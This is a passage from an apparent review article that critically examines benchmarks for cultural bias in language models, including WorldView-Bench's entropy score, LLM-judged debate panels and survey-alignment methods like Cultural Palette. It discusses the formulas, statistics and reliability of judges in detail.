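Rᵢ is the number of references to culture i. The Western share is 0.6, the Islamic and African shares are 0.2 each, and the other five are zero. To express the evenness of all eight shares in one number, the researchers calculate their entropy and divide it by the highest value it can take with eight categories:

H = −(P₁ log P₁ + P₂ log P₂ + … + P₈ log P₈)

S = H / log 8

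A category with no references adds nothing to H. With natural logarithms, H in this example is 0.95 and log 8 is 2.08, so S is 0.46. Entropy is zero when everything falls into one category and highest when all the categories are equal. *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026) uses the same formula to measure how varied the behaviour of a group of agents is.

Four invented answers to the question about sacrificing individual rights show how the score behaves.

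| Answer | Shares | S |
|---|---|---|
| One passing mention of each category | 12.5% each | 1.00 |
| A detailed comparison of Islamic and liberal arguments, with equal attention to both | 50% Islamic, 50% Western | 0.33 |
| A liberal essay with a few stray mentions of other cultures | 93% Western, 1% for each other category | 0.19 |
| A liberal essay with no other references | 100% Western | 0.00 |

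The comparison scores one-third because its entropy is log 2, a third of the maximum, log 8. Many readers would learn more from it than from the answer with a perfect score. In the third answer, the 93 Western references that make up the essay contribute 0.067 to the entropy, while each of the seven stray mentions contributes 0.046, so together the stray mentions add almost five times as much. The formula is very sensitive to the difference between no mention and one mention, so it detects total omission well but often misses neglect.

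Raising 8 to the power of S converts the score into the number of equally used categories that would produce it, which is easier to picture. This number is 2 for the detailed comparison and about 1.5 for the essay with stray mentions.

Entropy also doesn't show which culture the references favour. An essay with 93 per cent Islamic references would score 0.19 too, so a low score shows concentration, but only the shares show that it is Western. The score also doesn't depend on whether a reference is accurate or relevant to the question.

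Short answers have a lower maximum score. An answer with five references can cover at most five categories, so it cannot score above 0.77 even if each reference falls in a different category. *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity* (2025), which gives one model several cultural personas in turn, also rescales entropy to run from 0 to 1, but there a score of 1 means the most even spread possible for the number of answers collected. The same correction would suit a count of references.

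The score also depends on whether researchers score each answer and average the results, or pool the references first. If eight answers each draw on a single, different category, their average score is 0, but their pooled references score 1. WorldView-Bench reports a score for each topic and an average across topics, but does not state whether the team pooled the references within a topic. Pooling would raise the scores of single models more than the panel's, because the panel consults every cultural agent on every question. If the team did pool, individual answers from single models were narrower than the published scores suggest.

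### The results

The education study put 47 questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Twenty-five were about mathematics, economics, design, laboratory work or optimisation. Each model answered once with no special instructions and once with the multiplex prompt, which encourages the model to consider the wisdom of diverse traditions.

WorldView-Bench has 25 questions on each of seven topics: ethics, religion, lifestyle, cultural norms, traditions, history and technology. OpenAI's o1 model drafted the questions, and two human experts made the final decisions after an automatic check. Mushtaq and colleagues tested the same four models and added Gemini 2.0 Flash, Command-R, DeepSeek R1 and Fanar.

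| | Default | Multiplex prompt | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education study, GPT-4o | 2% | 28% | 98% |
| Education study, average of four models | 3.25% | 19% | Not tested |
| WorldView-Bench, average of eight models | 13% | 26% | 94% (GPT-4o only) |

The last row compares an average over eight models with a panel that ran on only one of them, GPT-4o. GPT-4o had the third-highest default score in WorldView-Bench and the second-highest with the multiplex prompt, so its own improvement was probably somewhat smaller than the row shows. The education study is a cleaner test because it compares GPT-4o with itself.

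The percentages are also easy to misread. Mushtaq and colleagues describe a score of 0.13 as "13% culturally inclusive" and conclude that the multiplex prompt, which scored 0.26, made models twice as inclusive. But these scores are equivalent to using about 1.3 and 1.7 categories equally. The panel's score of 94 per cent is equivalent to about seven categories. It is 81 percentage points above the default average, though they call it a 94 per cent improvement in their introduction.

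The results for the multiplex prompt vary a lot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 56 per cent in WorldView-Bench, while the other seven models averaged only about 22 per cent. In the education study, Claude had scored 24 per cent with a prompt built on the same principles. The questions are the most likely reason for the difference, since an answer about traditional festivals has more opportunity to mention several cultures than one about optimisation. A score therefore depends as much on the question set as on the model, so the panel's scores of 98 per cent on one set and 94 per cent on the other are not evidence that it got worse.

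Both studies support the claim that these models rarely refer to named non-Western cultures when nobody asks for cultural breadth. Even Fanar's answers contained only slightly more Islamic references than the other models' answers. A general instruction to think pluralistically helped, but one or two categories still dominated for most models.

### What the instructions explain

The panel's score is harder to interpret, because its equal word allowances ask for roughly what the score measures. The multiplex prompt set no such quota, so a full experiment would need four versions. These are the results for GPT-4o in the education study:

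| | No word allowance for each culture | Equal word allowance for each culture |
|---|---|---|
| One model, multiplex prompt | 28% | Not tested |
| Separate cultural agents | Not tested | 98% |

The top-right cell, a single model with a quota, matters most. If its answers slid back towards Western material after the first few paragraphs, that would be good evidence for drafting separately. The bottom-left cell would show whether agents without quotas still produce a balanced answer, or whether the synthesising agent gives most of the space to the draft that is easiest to use.

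Supporters of the panel can reasonably reply that asking for diverse traditions is not enough, since the multiplex prompt did so and GPT-4o still reached only 28 per cent. That result shows only that a vague request fails. "Consider the wisdom of diverse traditions" is a much weaker instruction than "write fifty words from each of these traditions", and language models generally follow specific instructions more easily.

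The high scores still rule out one possible failure, that the Multiplex Agent would favor a single category when it merged the drafts. The model it ran on put nearly all its references in one category when used on its own, but the merged answers referred to seven or eight categories in nearly equal numbers. The researchers achieved this with prompts alone. The result is useful for a teacher who wants a handout to include every tradition on a list. However, the test counts only mentions, so a token mention counts as much as an idea that changes the conclusion.

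### One model as writer and marker

GPT-4o wrote the panel's drafts, merged them, found the references in the result and judged its tone. The team chose automatic labelling partly because human annotators are slow and expensive and have their own biases. Neither study reports comparing GPT-4o's labels with those of human readers, so the model's error rate on this task is unknown.

Random errors would matter little beside a gap of 70 percentage points, but errors shared by the agents and the extractor are more worrying. Suppose GPT-4o associates African thought with community and Western thought with individual choice. Its African agent will write about community, and the extractor will classify that as African. An answer that used Kwame Gyekye's argument for a person's capacity to judge and choose, without naming him, might be counted as Western. Stereotypes of a tradition would then be easier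 to count than accurate accounts of the arguments within it.

The results also depend on whether an answer names its sources. If the Multiplex Agent writes "Islamic scholars emphasise justice", the extractor can easily identify the reference. If the agent decides a case by applying an Islamic jurist's condition that a danger must be certain, but doesn't say where the condition came from, the extractor may miss the reference or assign it to another culture. The second answer could then receive a lower Islamic share even though it makes more use of Islamic thought.

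Having a different model do the extraction would help somewhat. A better check would be to have readers who know each tradition mark a sample of the answers, and then to compare their counts with GPT-4o's.

### The "Others" category

"Others" covered all remaining cultures in the education study, but in WorldView-Bench it also includes references that are not cultural. For example, the benchmark has a question about whether putting work before personal life is beneficial in the long term. A model might discuss income, burnout and time with children without mentioning any culture. If the extractor puts all of this under "Others", the answer scores zero, the same as an answer with only Western references.

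Mushtaq and colleagues report that Western references dominated the default answers in WorldView-Bench, except for those under "Others". A low entropy score can therefore come from either a Western lean or general reasoning with no cultural labels, and the score alone cannot distinguish the two. Critics of single models may answer that apparently general reasoning often rests on Western assumptions. That is sometimes true, but showing it would require an argument about the content of the answer, which the score does not provide.

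The panel's figures have a different problem. The article reports a share of about 14 per cent, plus or minus two points, for each of the eight categories, but eight shares of 14 per cent add up to 112 per cent. Eight shares between 12 and 16 per cent could add up to 100, but their normalised entropy would be above 0.99, and the article reports 0.94. Seven equal shares and an empty eighth category would give 0.936 (log 7 / log 8), so "Others" must have been almost empty. Mushtaq and colleagues come close to saying so when they suggest that the personas kept the agents' references within the cultures they represented.

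An almost empty "Others" category is not a serious fault in an answer, since nobody needs an eighth of it to be miscellaneous. However, it affects how to interpret the improvement from 13 to 94 per cent. Part of the improvement may be a shift from Western references to a wider range, which would reduce a cultural lean. Another part may be a shift from unlabelled reasoning about burnout and income to statements about what each culture thinks of work, which might only add labels. Leaving non-cultural references out of the calculation would help to separate the two shifts.

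### Many cultures, one idea

An answer can give every culture an equal share and still be one-sided, as the question about colonial artifacts showed. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that fair representation of groups and diversity of knowledge can be independent, and that models need not always maximise diversity.

Another WorldView-Bench question asks whether wealthy nations have a moral obligation to aid poorer countries. One answer might cite Islamic almsgiving, Ubuntu, Buddhist generosity, Christian charity and something similar from each remaining category. It would score close to 1 but make only one point, that people who have plenty should share. Another answer might argue that aid is a duty of justice, that it is compensation for colonial rule, that it helps keep bad governments in power, and that fairer trade would do more good. If it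 drew its examples from European and American writers, it would score close to zero. This second answer should have included economists and philosophers from the countries that receive aid, but it still gives the reader far more to think about. A designer who tuned a panel to raise the score would steer it away from such answers.

### Positive, neutral and negative tone

In both studies, GPT-4o also classified the attitude of each answer towards each culture as positive, neutral or negative. In the education study, the default answers were mostly neutral, with some negative ones. The panel's answers were mostly positive, and Mushtaq and colleagues report no negative ones. In WorldView-Bench, neutral classifications equalled or outnumbered positive ones in the default answers. The multiplex prompt shifted the classifications slightly towards positive, and the panel's were 67.7 per cent positive.

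The researchers count this as a further improvement because they think a neutral tone may indicate disregard. They point out that developers train models to avoid hostile language, so models are rarely openly negative about a culture, and bias has to appear in other ways.

This argument is partly right. An answer that is warm about liberal democracy and flat about every other political tradition shows a kind of bias, even if no sentence is hostile. Detecting it requires comparing the tone towards different cultures within the same answer, which the total proportion of positive classifications cannot do. But a neutral tone is not always dismissive. The sentence "Islamic jurists disagree about when public necessity overrides a private claim" is neutral, and it takes the jurists more seriously than praise for their timeless wisdom would.

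The absence of negative sentiment may not be an achievement, for similar reasons. Twenty-two of the 47 education questions dealt with politics, ethics, philosophy, history or general knowledge, where an honest answer sometimes has to criticise what people did in the name of a culture. A good answer about colonial artifacts would say that European armies looted some of them. The personas also make praise likely, because each agent is instructed to represent its culture's values. As with the word allowances, the panel's instructions explain much of its score.

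### The published limitations and the prospects for a repeat

WorldView-Bench appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in April 2026. The main results are the same in both versions. The journal version has a longer discussion of limitations and a link to a public repository with the prompts and code; the preprint contained only a promise to release them.

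In both versions, the researchers acknowledge that the score depends on how well the extractor recognises subtle references. In the journal version, they add that GPT-4o is a closed model, which makes the evaluation hard for others to reproduce, and that the human reviewers had their own cultural assumptions and might have reinforced dominant views. They plan to recruit reviewers from a wider range of places. All the questions are in English, so the benchmark can miss meanings that exist only in other languages. The panel also costs more to run than a single prompt, although short drafts limit the expense, and the researchers suggest that training might eventually build the same breadth into one model. In the discussion, they do not mention that the task template overlaps with the score, or that they did not test a single prompt with quotas.

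Mushtaq and colleagues marked tests of statistical significance as not applicable in a reproducibility checklist attached to the preprint. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between a single prompt and the panel, but it could easily affect the ranking of individual models. For example, Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest models, had the highest default score in WorldView-Bench. The ranking deserves little weight until someone repeats the runs.

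The experiment is already difficult to repeat exactly. The article lists the version of GPT-4o only as "default", and OpenAI (2026) withdrew the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, though it left developers' access unchanged at the time. A repeat with newer models would be more informative, and the original reason for using GPT-4o throughout may no longer apply. According to CAMEL-AI's current documentation, designers can supply their own coordinator and task agents, each with its own model settings. Because the questions and code are public, another team could run the two untested versions of the experiment and use a model that had written none of the answers for the extraction.

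## Tests in which language models judge answers for cultural bias

Counting cultural references misses a common kind of bias, in which an answer favours a culture without naming it. For example, "For breakfast, people usually eat toast" presents the habits of some countries as everyone's. To catch such cases, researchers can have a language model, called a judge, read each answer and decide whether it leans towards a culture. Tan and colleagues used judges to test their panel, Multi-Agent Cultural Debate, and the benefit they measured depended heavily on which model did the judging.

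### The debate and its second-round prompt

The panel's five agents (Western, East Asian, African, Middle Eastern and South Asian) each write a draft and revise it once before the summary model merges the results. This takes eleven model calls, compared with one for a direct answer. Designers can add more rounds of revision.

The strategy for the second round is called "Seeking Common Ground while Reserving Differences", but its prompt covers only the search for common ground. The agents are instructed to align with one another's examples, look for a general answer and "maximize overall agreement", but not to keep any differences. The prompt therefore works against keeping whatever is distinctive in a draft.

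### The questions and the vote

The test set, CEBiasBench, has 100 questions in English and 100 in Chinese, on food, festivals, etiquette, daily habits and customs. Two of the researchers wrote candidate questions. GPT-4o then answered each one from five cultural perspectives, and the team dropped questions whose answers were much the same. Three researchers voted on the rest. The set therefore favours questions that GPT-4o answers differently for different cultures. This makes cultural bias easier to detect, but the results don't show how often it arises in ordinary use. The subjects are also light, so a panel that does well on them may still handle a dispute about individual rights badly.

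A judge gives each answer one of six labels: no bias, Western, East Asian, African, Middle Eastern, or other. The no-bias rate is the share of answers labelled "no bias". Tan and colleagues calculated it in two ways. In the first, they had eight different models judge every answer separately and averaged the eight rates. In the second, which they call Multi-Agent Vote, they had several judges with different cultural personas label each answer and kept the most common label.

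If labels tie, the lowest-numbered one wins, and "no bias" is number zero. If two of five judges choose "no bias", two choose "Western" and one chooses "East Asian", the result is "no bias", although three of the five saw a slant. The same can happen without a tie if those three judges choose three different labels, so the rule most favors answers whose slant is noticeable but hard to identify.

### The results for GPT-4o

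These are the no-bias rates for answers that GPT-4o wrote in English:

| Method | Average of eight judges | Judges' vote |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 47.6% | 69% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, then an answer | 40.8% | 69% |
| Debate without cultural personas | 39.5% | 59% |
| Multi-Agent Cultural Debate | 57.6% | 86% |

Ordinary debate scored worse than a direct answer on both measures, so discussion between agents was not enough to reduce the slant. The full method also raised the average when other models wrote the answers, from 43.9 to 58.0 per cent with Mistral-Large and from 53.0 to 62.0 per cent with Qwen3-8b.

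The comparison does not include a single model told to give an answer that would suit readers anywhere. The full method's agents receive a similar instruction in their second round, but the model that answers directly does not. Adding one such sentence to its prompt might achieve some of the gain for a tenth of the cost.

### How much depends on the judge

The average of 57.6 per cent combines judges that barely agree on anything. All eight read the same answers:

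| Judge | Direct answer | Full method | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4 | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 73% | 88% | +15 |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 94% | +34 |
| Qwen3-32b | 51% | 77% | +26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% | 54% | +13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30% | 21% | −9 |
| Mistral-Large | 17% | 17% | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10% | 11% | +1 |

GLM4 passed almost every answer and Llama almost none, so neither judge's scores could show much improvement. The size of the average gain depends largely on how many such judges the researchers included. The method would have gained 22 points with only GPT-5, GPT-4o, Qwen and DeepSeek-V3 as judges, and lost 2 with only the other four.

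The evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size. The full method beat the direct answer in 18 of the 24 pairs of writer and judge for the three models that wrote in English, tied in three and lost in three. DeepSeek-R1 rated the full method lower in the table, but this could easily be chance, and the same judge rated it higher when Mistral-Large or Qwen3-8b wrote the answers. It is harder to dismiss the reversal when Mistral-Large answered in Chinese, where Llama's no-bias rate fell from 27 per cent for direct answers to 10 per cent for the full method.

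Tan and colleagues present the vote as a remedy for this disagreement, but the disagreement was between models, and the voters were all GPT-4o with different personas. The vote replaces eight conflicting opinions with several versions of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was the judge that showed the largest gain. This is probably not because GPT-4o favours its own writing, since it also gave the full method much higher ratings when the other two models wrote the answers. It seems to have a threshold for "bias" that this kind of answer passes.

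### Which parts of the method matter

Tan and colleagues also removed or changed parts of the method, using the English questions and Qwen as the only judge.

| Version | No-bias rate |
|---|---|
| Full method: five agents, two rounds | 80% |
| No cultural personas | 59% |
| No common-ground strategy | 61% |
| One agent | 60% |
| Three agents | 70% |
| One round | 53% |
| Three rounds | 64% |

With 100 questions, the standard error is about 5 points for a rate of 60 per cent (√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049) and 4 points for a rate of 80 per cent. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 6 points, so gaps of less than about 12 points could be due to the choice of questions. The full method's lead of 16 to 27 points over most of the other versions exceeds that threshold, but its 10-point lead over the version with three agents and the 11-point gap between one round and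 three do not. This calculation treats the rates as independent, but every version answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison might be more precise.

It also leaves out other sources of error. The researchers ran everything only once to save money, so how much the rates would vary between runs is unknown. They also report two rounds as the best setting after trying one, two and three on the same questions, which tends to overstate the best setting's performance. They suggest that a third round removes too much cultural detail, but a fall from 80 to 64 per cent in a single run is weak evidence for any account of what repeated discussion does.

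The 80 per cent matches the main result for answers written by Qwen3-8b (GPT-4o's figure with this judge was 77 per cent). If Qwen3-8b also wrote the answers in this test, a more useful comparison is with its direct answers, which scored 63 per cent with the same judge. Removing the personas, the strategy or the second round would then leave the panel scoring slightly below the model's direct answers. A one-round panel, whose agents write in parallel before their answers are merged, would therefore gain nothing on this test.

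### Asking in another language

Tan and colleagues tested a simpler way to reduce a Western slant, asking in Chinese, and concluded that it mostly replaces the slant with an East Asian one. When GPT-4o judged its own direct answers, it labelled 40 per cent of the English answers Western and none East Asian, compared with 8 per cent Western and 38 per cent East Asian for the Chinese answers. The share it judged free of bias changed little, from 60 per cent in English to 53 per cent in Chinese. With the full method, the share of Chinese answers labelled East Asian fell to 20 per cent.

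This finding holds up better than most when the judge changes. None of the eight judges labelled any of GPT-4o's direct English answers East Asian, but seven gave that label to between 18 and 38 per cent of the Chinese ones. Those seven differ on how much Western slant remains in the Chinese answers. Three labelled more of them East Asian than Western, and four labelled more Western than East Asian, two of them by a single point.

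The researchers also used 378 Arabic prompts from an existing benchmark, CAMeL. GPT-5 judged that 33 of the direct answers leaned towards the Middle East and 17 towards the West. The full method raised the number of answers judged to have no slant from 327 to 366. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) reports a similar effect for everyday requests for advice. The same question asked in different languages received culturally different answers, though a model judged these answers too.

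Whether this shift is a fault depends on who is asking. Someone who asks in Chinese about breakfast may well live in China, so an answer about congee could be the most helpful one, even though it counts as an error under the no-slant standard.

### Removing cultural detail or adding it

An answer can get the "no bias" label by mentioning many places or none, but a reference count such as the Perspectives Distribution Score gives a higher score only for mentioning many. CEBiasBench's question about what people usually eat for breakfast shows where the two tests differ. The first two answers in this table come from Tan and colleagues' examples, and the last two are invented.

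| Answer | No-slant test | Evenness of references |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone: "eggs, toast, or cereal" | Fails as Western | 0 |
| GPT-4o panel: "a staple carbohydrate with a flavorful side" and a warm drink | Should pass | 0 |
| Toast, though some cultures have their own customs, such as congee in China, ful in Egypt, millet porridge in Kenya, arepas in Colombia and idli in southern India | May fail, since it treats toast as normal | About 0.86 |
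| It depends where they live: toast in Britain, congee in China, ful in Egypt, millet porridge in Kenya, arepas in Colombia or idli in southern India | Should pass | About 0.86 |

The panel's answer avoids a slant by naming no food. On a reference count, it would score zero if the extractor filed everything under "Others". If the extractor found no references, the score would be undefined because the formula would divide by zero. The third answer gets a high score (log 6 / log 8) because it mentions six categories equally often, even though it presents five of them as departures from the first.

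Most readers would prefer the fourth answer to the second, but both count equally towards the no-bias rate. Tuning a panel to raise that rate would probably produce more answers like the second, because an answer with no cultural detail gives a judge nothing to object to. The second-round prompt also encourages such answers by asking for a general one. Some answers were still specific, such as the Qwen3-8b panel's reply to the breakfast question, which mentioned bread, eggs, porridge, tea and coffee.

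Tan and colleagues counted the distinct content words per 100 characters to check whether their method loses information. The panel's answers averaged 8.65 and the direct answers 8.11. This shows that the panel's answers were not padded, but the measure also counts general words such as "staple", "carbohydrate" and "flavorful", so an answer can score well without naming any specific food.

A different agent system reduced unequal treatment of cultures in a similar way. In *InsideOut*, Wan, Chen and Chang (2025) had models write interviews between a reporter and local people in ten countries. A judge then decided whether the reporter sounded like an outsider to the interviewee's culture. In GPT-4o's original scripts, the reporter was judged an outsider in none of the American interviews and in 61 per cent of the others on average. The researchers then had agents with editorial tasks but no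 cultural identities criticise and rewrite the scripts. The version that did best on GPT-4o's scripts reduced the gap from 61 percentage points to 13.

The gap between the American interviews and the others shrank because the reporter became an outsider in most of them, 80 per cent of the American interviews and 93 per cent of the others. This is a success by the standard of Wan and colleagues, who define fairness as taking a consistent stance towards all cultures. But a Zambian reader might have hoped for interviews in Zambia as well informed as the American ones had been. The agents' instructions also listed both an insider's stance and assumed background knowledge as problems to fix, so the agents were rewriting the interviews to change what the judge measured.

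### How well models judge cultural content

Wan and colleagues compared seven candidate judges with two human annotators on 100 scripts. They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. The two annotators had a kappa of 0.60. Adding the best model, o4-mini, lowered it to 0.53, and adding the worst, Llama 3.1 8B, lowered it to −0.16. Tan and colleagues do not report comparing the labels on their panel's answers with human judgments, so there is no evidence about whether GLM4, Llama or GPT-4o identifies slant correctly.

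Other research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that language models judge best when they have a definite standard to check against. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), where riddles have accepted solutions, models agreed with human markers at a kappa of about 0.80, as closely as the markers agreed with each other. In *The Culture Within* (2026), two judges decided whether a response fitted a documented social norm, and each reached an agreement of about 0.72 with human annotators.

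Language models agree less with human raters when the judgement is more subjective. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on questions about daily life in eight Indian languages. On whether an answer met the requirements of the task, the models' correlation with people was 88 per cent as high as people's correlation with each other. On two more subjective qualities it was 58 and 66 per cent as high, although the models agreed with one another about as much as people did. Agreement among model judges is therefore poor evidence that they are right. Averaging the scores of more models brought the result closer to the models' shared view but no closer to the human one.

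Judges also miss errors that local readers notice. *JuICE* (2026) collects 7,470 cultural and linguistic errors from model-written stories, ideas and advice, all confirmed by native speakers from four countries. For example, one story set in Indonesia presents jasmine as a pleasant city smell, but many Indonesians associate it with funerals. No judge found more than 48 per cent of the errors that people had found. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), a Gemini judge and a human annotator agreed closely on language quality (0.83) but hardly at all on two other criteria (0.11 and 0.10). On both of those, the judge's average score was about ten times the human's. The study had only one human annotator, but the pattern is worrying for panels because they produce fluent prose about unfamiliar traditions.

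*CURE* (2025) provides the best evidence in favour of language-model judges. Its judge's scores correlated at between 0.72 and 0.81 with those of three trained annotators, and the correlation was highest for connotation, the kind of meaning at issue in the jasmine example. The annotators and the judge scored whole responses with the same rubric, whereas the judges in *JuICE* had to find each error themselves. A detailed rubric may therefore help. CEBiasBench's judges also shared a rubric, but it left them to decide what counts as a cultural tendency, and the share of the same answers that they rated as unbiased ranged from 11 to 99 per cent.

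Giving judges cultural personas adds less variety than it appears to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent votes a group of judges is worth:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the errors of nine models from seven families had a correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models worth 2.2 independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns product listings, reports a correlation of 0.34 between judges from different families and 0.53 between judges from the same family. At 0.53, five judges would be worth 1.6 independent votes. The correlation might be even higher among voters that all run on a single model, although their different personas could lower it.

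*Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely models with cultural personas match the judgments of people from those cultures. American and Chinese annotators rated images of food, clothing and buildings, and six models did the same task with American or Chinese personas. The personas moved the ratings in the expected direction, but even with an American persona, five of the six models rated Chinese images more like the Chinese annotators than the American ones. One reason is that the models rarely gave low ratings, and the Chinese annotators were more generous on most of the images where the two groups disagreed. A voter given a persona may therefore keep many of its underlying model's habits.

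The two groups in that study were each consistent, but their ratings were almost unrelated. *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) found similar disagreement among 60 people in 12 countries who judged whether short exchanges showed problems such as stereotyping or political bias. The majority verdicts of all 12 countries matched on only one of 11 questions. Annotators in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria were stricter about stereotypes than those elsewhere. With five people per country, the national differences are uncertain, but a single human answer key would clearly have hidden some real disagreement. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) goes further and argues that cultural writing has no clear reference point from which to measure bias, so it makes more sense to ask what position a model takes.

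That argument is a serious problem for a label called "no bias", but judges can still be useful for narrower questions, such as whether a reader in Nairobi would recognise their own breakfast in the answer. The wording of the question has to match the purpose of the test. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* describes a benchmark whose judge predicts whether a whole response represents a given user's view. The researchers changed the prompt to ask whether any perspective in the response represents that view, because the original prompt penalised answers that set out several views.

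*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking automated judges against people, especially on perspectives unfamiliar to the judge, and Lee and colleagues recommend reporting agreement with each group of people separately. To do this for CEBiasBench, a few readers from each of the five regions could in a day label GPT-4o's direct answers and the panel's English answers, which total 200 short texts.

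## Tests against people's survey answers and social norms

Survey answers are a more reliable standard than a model judge's opinion because people gave them before anyone ran the panel, and they do not change with the choice of judge. If about 67 per cent of New Zealanders prefer freedom to equality and a panel predicts 30 per cent, the panel is wrong, and another team can confirm it. By contrast, the model judges in Tan and colleagues' test disagreed widely about the same answers.

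Survey tests measure cultural alignment, not how well a panel combines traditions. Most give the panel a country and a multiple-choice question, then compare its prediction with the share of people in that country who chose each option.

### From political communities to continents

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) introduced a design that later systems adapt or use for comparison. The researchers trained six copies of a small model, Mistral 7B, on news and social media from the political left, centre and right. Each copy comments on the question, and a main model then uses the comments in one of three ways, which correspond to the three kinds of pluralism. It can summarise all of them in one response (Overton), or pick the comment that best reflects a requested attribute and answer from that (steerable). In the distributional mode, it reads one comment at a time and gives a probability for each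 answer option. A program then averages the six results:

d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₆d₆

Here dᵢ is the set of probabilities the model gave after reading comment i, and the weights add up to 1. The weights can follow population shares, such as the proportions of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents. Only the Overton mode produces a synthesis, and the survey tests use the other two modes.

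On American survey questions, the steerable mode raised ChatGPT's accuracy in predicting a group's most common answer from 53.1 to 56.4 per cent, and Llama 2 13B's from 44.8 to 50.8 per cent. The improvement was largest for groups defined by political party, as one would expect from agents trained on partisan texts. Simply telling ChatGPT to reflect diverse values lowered its accuracy to 48.9 per cent.

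Yuan, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Palette*, replaced the political communities with five continents: Africa, America, Asia, Europe and Oceania. They took 7,805 questions that people around the world had asked chatbots and had GPT-4o answer each one from every continent's perspective. GPT-4o also revised the answers to remove overlaps between continents, which made the five sets easy to tell apart. The researchers then trained one small model per continent to prefer that continent's answers over those from the other four.

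Given a question and a country, each of the five models drafts an answer. The synthesising agent, called the Meta Agent, reinterprets the drafts from the country's point of view and then chooses an answer. The Meta Agent is a blend of the five models. For each prompt, a formula weights the continents according to the country mentioned and mixes parts of the models' parameters in those proportions.

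One published example is the question of whether New Zealanders would put freedom or equality first. The African and Asian agents chose equality, and the American and Oceanian agents chose freedom. The European agent answered "don't know" because it considered the question a false dichotomy. The Meta Agent chose freedom, as did about 67 per cent of the people surveyed. It succeeded by choosing which drafts to follow, and its answer did not need to include anything from the others.

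Yuan and colleagues tested the system on 18 countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of questions from international opinion surveys. Higher scores mean a closer match to people's survey answers.

| System | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 63.76 | 61.18 |
| Prompt asking for diverse perspectives | 66.43 | 61.58 |
| One community model, chosen to suit the question | 72.94 | 69.25 |
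| Modular Pluralism | 73.82 | 69.51 |
| Cultural Palette | 75.90 | 73.64 |
| Cultural Palette without the blended parameters | 70.60 | 67.29 |
| Cultural Palette without the five drafts | 71.85 | 66.75 |
| Cultural Palette without the reinterpretation step | 75.18 | 71.69 |

GPT-4o, which wrote the training answers, scored 71.88 without a panel. With Llama, about 70 per cent of the gain over Modular Pluralism came from the eight countries that the researchers class as African or Asian.

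Removing the separate drafts lowered scores by 4 points with Llama and 7 with Qwen, which gives some support for using them. The Qwen figure is less reliable than it looks, because about a third of the loss came from Britain and Zimbabwe, where Qwen scored below 50 without drafts. Yuan and colleagues describe the blended parameters as the most important component for Qwen, but their figures show a slightly larger loss from removing the drafts.

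They also trained a single model on the answers from all five continents, the obvious alternative to five separate models. The Llama version scored 67.37. The published scores for the Qwen version are identical in all 18 countries to those for Llama with the diversity prompt. This is almost certainly a copying error, so only the Llama version can be used for the comparison.

### What a two-point lead means

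The paper prints this scoring formula:

S = 1 − ½ KL(P‖M) − ½ KL(Q‖M)

P is the panel's distribution over the answer options, Q is the survey's, and M is the average of the two. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. For each option, it multiplies the first distribution's probability by the logarithm of that probability divided by the second distribution's, then adds up the results.

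Suppose a survey splits 70/30 and a system that knows nothing about the country answers 50/50. Their average, M, is 60/40. With natural logarithms, the survey's divergence from M is 0.7 log(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.4) = 0.0216, and the system's is 0.5 log(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.4) = 0.0204. The two divergences average 0.021, so the uninformed answer scores about 0.98.

The text of the paper calls the measure a Jensen–Shannon distance, but a distance would be the square root of the amount that the formula subtracts. The choice makes a large difference to the scores:

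| Answer, when the survey splits 70/30 | Printed formula | With the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50/50 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| 30/70 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 100/0 | 0.88 | 0.66 |

In both versions, an answer that misidentifies the majority option scores better than one that puts all its probability on the correct option. A system can therefore score much better by being less certain, even with no new information about the country. Language models tend to put most of their probability on one option, and averaging several agents' distributions spreads it out.

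The researchers probably used the square root to compute the published scores. Under the printed formula, a 50/50 answer to a two-option question scores at least 0.78, even if everyone surveyed chose the same option, yet the best average in the paper is 0.76. If the researchers did use the printed formula, a program that always rated the options equally likely might have beaten every system they tested. They did not test such a program, so it is hard to tell how much of any score reflects knowledge of the countries.

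Yuan and colleagues also report how strongly the predictions correlate with the survey results, which shows whether the options that a system rated as likely were the ones that many people chose. Modular Pluralism's correlation was −0.044 and Cultural Palette's was 0.555, although their scores differed by only about two points with Llama. Modular Pluralism's predictions were almost unrelated to which answers each country favoured, while Cultural Palette's matched them moderately well. Correlation has a different weakness, since it ignores the size of the gap between options. A prediction of 51/49 correlates perfectly with a 70/30 split, so a test should report both the correlation and the score.

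The researchers attribute Modular Pluralism's low correlation to training on individual countries, where data are sparse. But its original community models were trained on partisan texts, which may have contained little about opinion in Ethiopia or Thailand.

### Agents built from survey respondents

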